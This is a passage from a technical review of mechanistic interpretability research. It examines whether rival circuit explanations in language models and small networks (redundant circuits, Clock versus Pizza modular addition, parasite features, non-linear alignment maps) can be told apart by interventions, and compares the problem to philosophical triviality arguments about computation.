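Researchers have also found multiple circuits for the same behaviour in language models, where they can't list every circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the same task but share as few connections as possible. The task, which Sun and Toneva also used, is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that had only 96 in common. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in every circuit.

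Another result from Chen and colleagues makes it less clear that this is redundancy. Removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give. The rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the second circuit. If the second circuit were a spare, the model should have kept working. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or perhaps the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The search also favoured circuits whose removal makes the model fail at the task, so it would tend to miss true spares. Chen and colleagues argue that the circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but running each one alone can't show that.

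They also tested three connections that form a very small circuit. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that none mattered much.

Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) makes a stronger case for rivalry, using the same task and GPT-2 small. Mahale ran circuit searches with thousands of combinations of settings taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Their functions agreed barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two most common conclusions were that the behaviour is mainly in the early layers and that it is mainly in the late layers. Mahale considers these contradictory.

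The conclusions contradict each other as claims about where the whole model performs the task, but as claims about two circuits they could both be true, since one set of connections can be mostly early and another mostly late. The settings also test somewhat different things. The most influential setting was the measure of how well a circuit performs, and holding it fixed reduced the share of pairs with conflicting conclusions from 73% to 59%. Méloux and colleagues would count two circuits as incompatible only if they were found using the same standard of success, so part of the disagreement falls outside their definition. Much of it remains, though, and even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about which layers mattered most. Mahale's results are therefore a good reason not to assume that every pair of circuits is interchangeable.

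### Different circuits with a shared core

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, which tests copying, a model sees five random words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and should produce the sixth. The researchers varied how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

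The circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their connections. Someone who compared only the connections might conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

To test this, the researchers began with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. The added connections helped with words from other bands 81–97% as much as with words from their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own band. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that this core lacked. The researchers also copied activations from runs on one band into runs on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations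 at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference when both runs came from the same band.

Most of these circuits therefore seem to be variants of one mechanism, with a common core and some optional connections. They don't seem able to fully replace one another, since disabling a circuit in the full model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the other six. There may still be redundancy among the optional connections or between parts of the core. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that only disabling several circuits in a targeted way would show whether the model contains independent pathways, but they didn't run that test.

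Finding no difference is informative only if the method could have found one. The researchers therefore trained ten small models to follow two rules, which were to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table after another. In six of the models, they confirmed separately that the two rules relied on different components. The original tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, and circuits for different rules by 21%. Connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

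This control makes the copying result more convincing, but it used small models built to have two separate mechanisms, and specialisation in an ordinary language model could be subtler. The main test could reliably detect only advantages of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It also treated each connection as a single item across all positions in the text, so it could have missed bands that use the same connection at different positions or for different information.

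Some circuits transferred better than others. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the common words scored only 72% on rare ones. The researchers attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. On a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models, but the broad pattern of different connections and similar function held.

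### Many ways to change an answer

Ömer Tekin Yavuz took a different approach in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, working with groups of just 12 neurons. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, inspired the work. A language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. This shows that the 18 neurons matter, but not whether all of them are necessary or whether others would have worked just as well.

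Yavuz used three smaller models and two-step questions. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer (Simba, in this example) above the final one. Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

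The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer (3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B).

Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model preferred the right answer by a small margin, and in 4 of the 13 where the margin was large. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves caution. But the pattern is to be expected, because each neuron contributed a little to the margin and their effects roughly added up. A small margin therefore took fewer neurons, which left more to form other subsets. Similarly, if four people can move a car and twelve are nearby, three separate teams could each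 move it, and nobody would call the teams rival theories of how the car moves.

These numbers apply only to the 12 neurons that Yavuz selected for each question. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the model's scores for the two answers, without checking what text the model would generate.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a further test can separate real rivals. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons could be carrying information about the particular city, or supplying a constant signal that the model needs whatever the city is. Replacing their activations with values from other capital-city questions made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons therefore seem to supply a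 constant signal. The zeroing result illustrates one of several ways in which a spurious feature can pass a causal test.

### What a good score leaves open

Mistakes like this are easier to make if researchers treat a good score as proof that they have found the mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined how often papers make this inference. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to single out one explanation. For a circuit found by copying activations, one assumption is that the circuit includes every pathway contributing to the behaviour. Another is that the copying doesn't activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. A circuit can score perfectly even if both assumptions are false.

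Lin and Liu first audited ten papers, and none had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions needed, and three did so partly. The other two clearly separated the score from the causal claim, and both were mainly about how such scores can mislead. One of the five introduced the sentence-completion task used by Chen and colleagues and by Mahale, and presented a circuit for it.

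Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and found the same substitution in 19 or 26 of them, depending on how they resolved disagreements. This result is weaker because the coders agreed only moderately and worked from abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal whether a paper had a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately, so neither audit shows how common the substitution is in the field, though the audit of ten papers does show that some prominent work makes it.

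The assumption that a circuit includes every pathway also makes redundant circuits look like rivals. A good score supports the claim that a circuit can produce the behaviour, but not the claim that it is the mechanism. Another circuit with an equally good score threatens only the second claim.

### Which reading the ties support

The epistemic reading fits most of these findings. In the small networks, at least some of the interpretations imply opposite results for interventions that nobody reported trying. In the language models, researchers could answer the main open question by disabling several circuits separately and together. A few ties, like the one between AND and NAND, are differences only in notation. None of these studies found two incompatible explanations that agree on every intervention, but none tried enough interventions to establish such a case.

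The epistemic reading also holds that one of the rivals is right, but the findings support this claim less. If two units share the work, more tests would rule out both of the explanations that name only one. If researchers set the activations freely, all of the roughly 45,500 gate interpretations of the first XOR network might also fail somewhere, as the logic explanation did in the hand-built XOR network. The correct explanation might then involve counts or other graded quantities, which the search for logic gates could not have found.

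## Which rival explanations have further tests told apart?

The best-studied case in which further tests separated rival explanations involves networks that add numbers on a circle.

### Clock and Pizza

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small networks learn this task well. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven papers in which trained networks arranged the numbers in a circle, but there is more than one way to add using a circle.

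In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around at 59. The networks first turned each input number into an embedding, a list of values that training adjusts, and the embeddings formed circles. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described an algorithm for the next step. Zhong and colleagues call it the Clock, and it adds the two numbers' angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees, so they add up to 390 degrees, which is 30 degrees past a full turn, or 1 o'clock.

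A network doesn't have the angles themselves, only the cosine and sine of each. To add the angles it needs the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and a similar one for the sine, so it has to multiply one input's values by the other's. ReLU units have no direct way to do this. Attention does, because it computes from the inputs how much weight each one gets and then multiplies by that weight. (Attention is a standard part of the transformer, the design behind most language models.)

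The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is close to the centre of the clock face, in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoint of 11 and 2 is further out in the same direction, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on a single line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. Midpoints on either side of the centre give the same answer, so the computation requires absolute values rather than products. Two ReLU units can produce an absolute value because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

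Both algorithms finish by giving each candidate answer *c* a score, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest one. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for inputs *a* and *b* are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the distance from the centre to the midpoint. It is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't change which one scores highest unless it is zero. It does change the right answer's score, as these clock-face examples show.

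| Inputs | Right answer | Its Clock score | Its Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows a case that the Pizza handles poorly. Two numbers directly opposite each other on the circle have their midpoint at the centre, which is on every line. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

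Zhong and colleagues used these differences to test two networks, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention weights were fixed, so it could not use them to multiply. They first measured how much the right answer's score depended on the gap between the inputs. On a scale where 0 means the gap fully determines the score and 1 means it explains none of the score's variation, the fixed-attention network got 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They also measured how the scores responded to small changes in each embedding. In the Pizza, only the average of the two embeddings matters, so changing either one has the same effect. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

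In another test, the researchers edited the weights. Each network had several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each, and they deleted all but one. With one circle, the fixed-attention network failed completely at certain gaps between the inputs, and its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the gap, and it reached 100% with three circles.

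With a single circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Without the Pizza for comparison, 75% could have passed for a decent but noisy fit. The two explanations accounted for the network's answers equally well, but examining its scores and editing its weights were enough to rule out the Clock for this network.

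### Was the rivalry a matter of level?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder limits the number to an evenly spaced set, called a coset, and only 10 is in both sets.

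A prime like 59 has no smaller factors to provide such remainders. But a unit whose activation rises and falls like a wave can do something similar by responding to the numbers near the wave's peaks, a set McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. A few waves of different frequencies are high together only at the right answer.

They found units of this kind in the first layer of networks with ordinary attention, with fixed attention and with none. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the units with fitted waves without reducing the network's accuracy. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, the number at which addition wraps around, as their theory predicts. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that matched exact cosets.

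McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points level by level. One program may implement it with a linked list and another with a queue. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are rival accounts of how a network handles a single frequency, but both are compatible with the same account of how it combines frequencies.

This settles a dispute about whether networks that learn modular addition have anything in common, but it doesn't make the Clock and the Pizza equivalent. Their scores still differ by a measurable factor, and anyone predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know which of the two it runs.

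In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, make the stronger claim that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks at all. They took the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples and analysed all the first-layer units with the same frequency together. In a Clock, the inputs should form a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as the Pizza predicts, and two directions in activation space accounted for over 99% of the variation. The method can also detect other shapes. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side, the inputs formed the surface of a doughnut, which takes four directions to describe.

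The argument depends on what each unit computes before ReLU. If *x* and *y* are the angles of the two inputs, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues model a unit as a wave in *x* plus a wave in *y*. When both waves have the same offset φ, the sum simplifies:

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = cos φ (cos x + cos y) − sin φ (sin x + sin y)

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so a unit of this kind depends on the inputs only through their midpoint. The Clock needs products like cos x cos y, and the formula contains none. The paper's theorem that the Clock cannot occur therefore follows almost directly from its assumption about the units, so the argument depends on the evidence for that assumption.

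That evidence is good but leaves some exceptions. In the networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer units also contain a wave in the sum of the inputs, which the Clock requires. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the two measures from 2023 to many networks, the results for ordinary and fixed attention overlapped on both measures. The typical values still differed, and they differed a lot for sensitivity to the embeddings. The researchers describe the two kinds of network as nearly the same, which fits the data better than calling them identical.

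Only part of the disagreement, therefore, came from describing the networks at different levels. The abstract algorithm describes what the networks share, but if the later paper is right, the Clock was a mistaken account of how these networks handle a frequency. As the epistemic reading would lead us to expect, further measurements counted against one of the rivals. It is still unclear how much of the Clock's multiplication the ordinary network does, but it may do a little.

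McCracken and colleagues describe a related dispute about networks that learn to combine reorderings of a list. Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices, generalising the Clock. Stander and colleagues then found circuits based on cosets instead in networks trained the same way. McCracken and colleagues take this to refute the claim that the matrix account is universal. They suggest that exact or approximate cosets will appear in every task of this family, called group multiplication. Reordering lists and adding on a circle are at opposite extremes of the family, and McCracken and colleagues did not test the tasks in between.

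### Parasite features

The Clock and the Pizza were rival explanations of the same answers, and both were sensible algorithms. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of explanation that passes interchange interventions because the alignment map has connected two unrelated parts of a network.

A direction in activation space can be discriminative, steering, or both. Inputs of one type have high values along a discriminative direction, and inputs of another type have low ones. Pushing the activations along a steering direction changes the output in a predictable way. If a network really uses some piece of information, a single direction can do both. For example, it may separate singular subjects from plural ones and also control whether the next verb is "is" or "are". In a parasite feature, the alignment map combines a discriminative direction with an unrelated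 steering direction.

Sutter and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Take a language model that chooses verbs correctly, and add one unit that records the subject's gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. Now suppose another direction controls the verb, with −0.5 for a singular subject and +0.5 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" whenever this value is above zero. A sentence about a man has the values (−1, −0.5), and one about a woman has (+1, −0.5).

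A researcher picks the diagonal direction halfway between gender and number, and copies the position along it from the woman's sentence to the man's. The two sentences differ by 2 in gender and have the same value for number. Moving along the diagonal changes both values equally, so the man's sentence goes from (−1, −0.5) to (0, +0.5). The verb becomes plural because of the change in number, and the change in gender has no effect. It looks as if gender controls the verb, although no connection in the network leads from gender to the verb.

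In general, an intervention of this kind reads the difference between two runs along one direction and writes it along another:

new activation = old activation + (difference along the reading direction) × (writing direction)

When the alignment map is a rotation, it must read and write along the same direction, which is why the example needs a diagonal. A map that can also stretch the space can read gender and write number directly. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two types of input are far enough apart relative to the variation within each type and the push needed to change the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Even simple alignment maps can therefore fit algorithms that the network doesn't run.

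They then looked for parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained an alignment map to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb, and it also worked on sentences outside the training set. Nobody is likely to believe that the model uses plural verbs for feminine subjects, because without the intervention it doesn't normally follow "the woman" with "are".

The other main case is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they add 7 and 4 to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. In an earlier benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers had proposed that language models might use a similar carry. To test this, a researcher can run a model on 27 + 64 and replace the supposed carry variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry. If the model uses that variable to carry, its answer should fall from 91 to 81.

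Sutter and colleagues looked for a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. They could not find one that worked using rotations alone, but they could when they followed a rotation with stretching in only two dimensions. At this point, two explanations fit both the model's ordinary answers and the interchange interventions. This combined map might pick out the carry that the model uses, or it might connect information about the carry to an unrelated direction that changes the answer by 10.

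To tell the rival explanations apart, the researchers mapped the two-dimensional plane that the alignment map had found. They moved activations to points all over it, including points that no input produces, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. Ordinary inputs of both types sat in the region where the answer stayed the same. For comparison, the researchers mapped a feature that the model plausibly does use in ordinary verb agreement, whether the subject is singular or plural. Singular and plural sentences each sat in the region that produced the matching verb.

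They also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13. The drop was slightly larger than the typical variation among random planes, but one would expect many more mistakes if the model relied on this plane for its carries. The researchers caution that other parts of the model may have compensated, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses the plane.

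In a further check that didn't involve removing anything, the researchers trained new maps in which the carry was supposed to change the answer by 1, by 2, and so on up to 9. No sensible method of addition works like this, yet every map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. The original map would therefore probably have succeeded whether or not the model uses the carry to add 10, so its success is weak evidence that the model does.

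This check matters because Sutter and colleagues have no exact definition of "unrelated" directions. They say two directions are normally unrelated if they concern unconnected facts about the input or do not interact in the model's computation. Gender and verb number are clearly unconnected in English, but a carry and a change of 10 are not, because people get the extra 10 by carrying. The case for a parasite therefore has to depend on the tests.

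Together, the tests make the parasite explanation much more likely for this plane, but they do not show how the model adds. Sutter and colleagues point out that the model might still have a carry variable in a non-linear form, which their maps could not find.

### A dispute that measurements did not settle

An earlier argument about interchange interventions began with a similar observation. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that copying activations along one direction can create a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the warning was too broad.

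Makelov and colleagues explain the problem with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units:

h1 = x

h2 = 0

h3 = x

y = 2·h2 + h3

The unit h1 is disconnected, meaning its value has no effect on the output. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is zero on every input. That leaves h3, which seems to carry the signal.

Suppose the network is running on 1, and a researcher copies in values from a run on 5. Copying h3 changes the output to 5. The researcher could also copy the sum h1 + h2 and leave the difference h1 − h2 alone. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. An explanation that places *x* in h1 + h2 therefore has the same perfect interchange intervention accuracy as one that places it in h3. According to Makelov and colleagues, only the explanation using h3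 is faithful. In the other, the information comes from the disconnected unit, h1, but affects the output through the dormant unit, h2.

The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was again to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, and they searched for a direction that carries the order of the names. They looked first in a layer of ordinary units that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. Copying along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. At least three quarters of the dimensions in this layer have no effect on the next step of the computation. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Copying the whole layer increased the preference by 8%.

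By contrast, copying along a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually came to favour the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after removing the part of the direction that does not affect the relevant later components, and copying the entire residual stream at that point gave a reduction of 123.6%. The three effects were similar, as expected if the direction carries information that the model uses.

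The researchers also found an effective direction in the original layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, and the effect was even stronger. A search that succeeds on random weights can't rely on anything the layer has learned. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, they found directions that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Removing the ignored part eliminated these effects too.

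Wu and colleagues' objection, as Sutter and colleagues summarise it, is to the interpretation of these measurements, not to the measurements themselves. Earlier parts of a network may store information along a direction that has a component later parts ignore. An intervention that uses this component isn't automatically misleading, because the component can belong to a genuine representation.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats an ignored part as proof of an illusion, because almost any direction in a space of 3,072 dimensions, at least 2,304 of which have no effect, will have such a part. The reply is weaker against the test that removes the ignored part. If the activations for the two name orders differed along the whole direction, the remaining part would make the same change to the output, and the effect would survive. In the original layer, most of the effect disappeared. The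 measurements therefore support Makelov and colleagues' account of the layer, in which activations vary little with name order along the part of the direction that can affect the output.

It is harder to say what follows about the mechanism, and the three-unit network shows why. Since 2·h2 equals (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2), we can rewrite its output as:

y = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) + h3

On ordinary inputs both brackets equal *x*, so the network appears to add *x*, subtract it, then add it again. On this description, two active signals cancel out and nothing is dormant. Copying h1 + h2 changes one of these signals without the other. Makelov and colleagues accept this as an equivalent view of the phenomenon. They also note that the labels "disconnected", "dormant" and "faithful" are artificial in this small network, because rotating the hidden layer gives the supposedly illusory direction the role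 that h3 had.

They don't think the same applies to real language models. A comparable rotation there would have to mix activations from different components, such as a single layer and the residual stream. If the contested directions were genuine, nearly every layer of this kind between two communicating components would also have to contain a pair of perfectly cancelling signals, which they find implausible. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on assumptions about what a trained network is likely to contain and which parts count as natural units. They do not identify an intervention for which the two descriptions predict different results.

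No intervention can separate the two explanations of the three-unit network, because their formulas for *y* are equal whatever values the units take. Wider tests could separate the Clock from the Pizza, and a real carry from a parasite, because those explanations predict different results in some cases. In the three-unit network, they can show exactly how the output responds to each unit, but not whether the mechanism includes a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate.

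## Can any algorithm be made to fit any network?

The alignment maps that produced parasite features were linear, so they could rotate or stretch the activation space but not bend it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if an alignment map can instead be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, as long as the network meets a few conditions. The fit scores 100% on interchange intervention accuracy, the usual measure.

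The metaphysical reading requires incompatible explanations that no intervention could distinguish. This theorem might provide an unlimited number of them, depending on how the proof works.

### How the proof works

An alignment map converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new values, and the researcher assigns some of these values to each of the algorithm's variables. An interchange intervention copies the values assigned to a variable from one run of the network into another, then applies the map in reverse to turn the result back into activations.

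The theorem makes five assumptions:

- Someone could number the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text or digital images.
- No layer gives two different inputs exactly the same activations.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
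- The network solves the task.

Large networks probably meet most of these conditions. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct if its numbers have unlimited precision. Small networks can fail to keep inputs distinct, as in the hand-built XOR network, whose hidden units have the same values on 0,1 as on 1,0. An algorithm for XOR might store the first bit and later compare it with the second. Copying the stored bit from a run on 1,0 into a run on 0,0 should then change the answer to 1, while copying it from a run on 0,1 should leave the answer at 0. The hidden activations are identical in the two cases, so no map can produce both results.

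Suppose another XOR network has two hidden units and gives each of the four inputs its own pair of activations. The inputs 0,0; 0,1; 1,0; and 1,1 are numbered 1 to 4. The map replaces the activations for each input with that input's number written twice, so the run on 0,0 becomes (1, 1) and the run on 1,0 becomes (3, 3). The first number in each pair carries the algorithm's variable. Copying it from the run on 1,0 into the run on 0,0 gives (3, 1). None of the four inputs produces that pair, so whoever builds the map can match it to activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

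| Original run | Variable copied from | Pair after copying | Required answer if the variable is the first bit | Required answer if the variable is the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 1,0 | (3, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 0,0 | 0,1 | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 0,0 | 1,1 | (4, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1,1 | 1,0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 |

The network fits both algorithms perfectly, because the builder fills in the right answer for each of the twelve mixed pairs. Text has infinitely many mixed cases, but there are still enough activation settings for the construction to work. The mixed cases can be numbered in a list, while the settings that lead to a given answer are too numerous for any such list, like the points on a line. Real computers store activations with limited precision, so strictly speaking the theorem describes an idealised network.

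The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from real inputs, directly or through earlier interventions of the same kind. It doesn't cover setting activations to arbitrary values or editing weights. It also proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, because it relies on complete information about the network and its hidden states. They point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs.

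### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

To find out what researchers could learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues began with the matching task on two pairs of objects, representing each object as a list of four numbers. They trained small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units to more than 99% accuracy, then tried to fit three algorithms to them. The first algorithm checks each pair separately and compares the results. The second stores only the result for the first pair and does the rest in a single step. The third stores a copy of the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end.

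The experiments used three kinds of alignment map. Identity maps assign whole units to each variable, linear maps rotate the activation space first, and non-linear maps are small reversible neural networks. Identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, the two algorithms that store verdicts fitted well in the early layers but much less well in the third, so a researcher using only these maps might have concluded that the verdicts were hard to find by that point. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer.

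The non-linear maps also worked on networks with random weights, which had never learned the task. For the algorithm that checks both pairs, the most complex maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% on these networks.

The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which is chance on a yes-or-no task. The theorem suggests that a better map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they hadn't found it. A map trained on 1.28 million interventions scored no more than 55% even on those interventions, while one trained on only 1,000 scored over 99% on its own training set. Apparently the map could memorise the answers for a small set of interventions but not for a large one.

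The network also made the mapping harder by placing some inputs very close together, though it kept all the sampled inputs distinct. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same two verdicts were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for pairs with different verdicts. The first object's identity could still be recovered in principle, but the map would have had to magnify these tiny differences.

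Sutter and colleagues then studied Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving the drink is the first or second person named. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained models of every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

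In the largest model, the skill began to appear around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before that point. Simpler non-linear maps caught up as training went on, and linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

### Does the map do the computing?

These results don't show that incompatible explanations can agree on every intervention. Each of the two XOR algorithms in the table has its own map, so "copy the stored bit" means a different change to the activations under each. Making the change defined by one map can put the network into a state to which the other map assigns no bit, and the other explanation then makes no prediction about the result. Someone could extend both explanations to every setting of the units, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the extended versions to be correct.

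The untrained language models fail a much simpler test. An untrained Pythia doesn't complete ordinary sentences correctly, as it would if it ran the algorithm for finding the right name. It could still get a near-perfect score because the trials combined activations from different sentences, and the map had learned to turn these combinations into activations that lead to the right name. Copying a sentence's activations into a run on the same sentence would have changed nothing, so the model would still have made its usual mistakes. The model lacked the skill, so the map must have learned it during the search.

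A network that does solve the task passes this test, so it is harder to tell how much the map contributes. The proof relies on the network only for a distinct record of each input and some way of reaching each answer, while the map supplies everything in between, including the results of interventions on the algorithm's variables. An explanation that fits only because of such a map gives almost no information about how the network gets from its inputs to its answers.

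### A rock that runs every program

Philosophers were discussing a similar problem long before anyone trained alignment maps. A triviality argument is meant to show that, under some definition of computation, nearly everything computes nearly everything, so saying that a brain or a laptop runs a particular program would be uninformative. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers (1996) reconstructs it and replies to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

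Putnam argued that a rock implements every simple machine that moves through a fixed sequence of states. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. We can label the ranges of states it passes through in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B. If we define A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does. We could match the rock to any other machine of this type by grouping the ranges differently.

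Chalmers replies that a program also determines what would happen in circumstances that never arise. The rock's history matches one run of the machine, but if a passing truck had shaken the rock at 12:03, nothing ensures that it would have moved to the right state. A system implements a program only if, whenever it is in a given state, it moves to the correct next one. In his rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends only the weaker claim that every open system reproduces the sequence of states in one run over a limited period.

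Chalmers found that his requirement was not strict enough. Suppose a device keeps a separate record of every sequence of inputs it receives, and also has a dial that stays where it is set. We can group the device's states so that it matches every simple machine that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The match holds even for inputs the device never receives. Such a device, if it always outputs 0, would then count as running a program that tests whether a number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

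This resembles the theorem of Sutter and colleagues. Both start with a system that gives the right outputs and has a different internal state for every input, and both then use a mapping to match those states to the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues therefore describe the theorem as a stronger triviality argument.

The theorem is stronger because Chalmers's solution does not block it. He proposed that a program's states should have several components, each corresponding to a separate physical region of the system. Very few systems have the right arrangement of interacting parts to meet this requirement by accident. The equivalent in a neural network would be to give each variable its own units, as an identity map does. The theorem allows a variable to be any reversible mixture of the units in a layer, so the requirement of separate regions no longer constrains it.

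Applying Chalmers's rule strictly to neural networks would block the theorem. But the verdicts in the trained matching network appeared only after a rotation, which mixes units, so anyone who wants to say that the network runs the algorithm has to allow some mixing and decide how much.

### One gate that is both AND and OR

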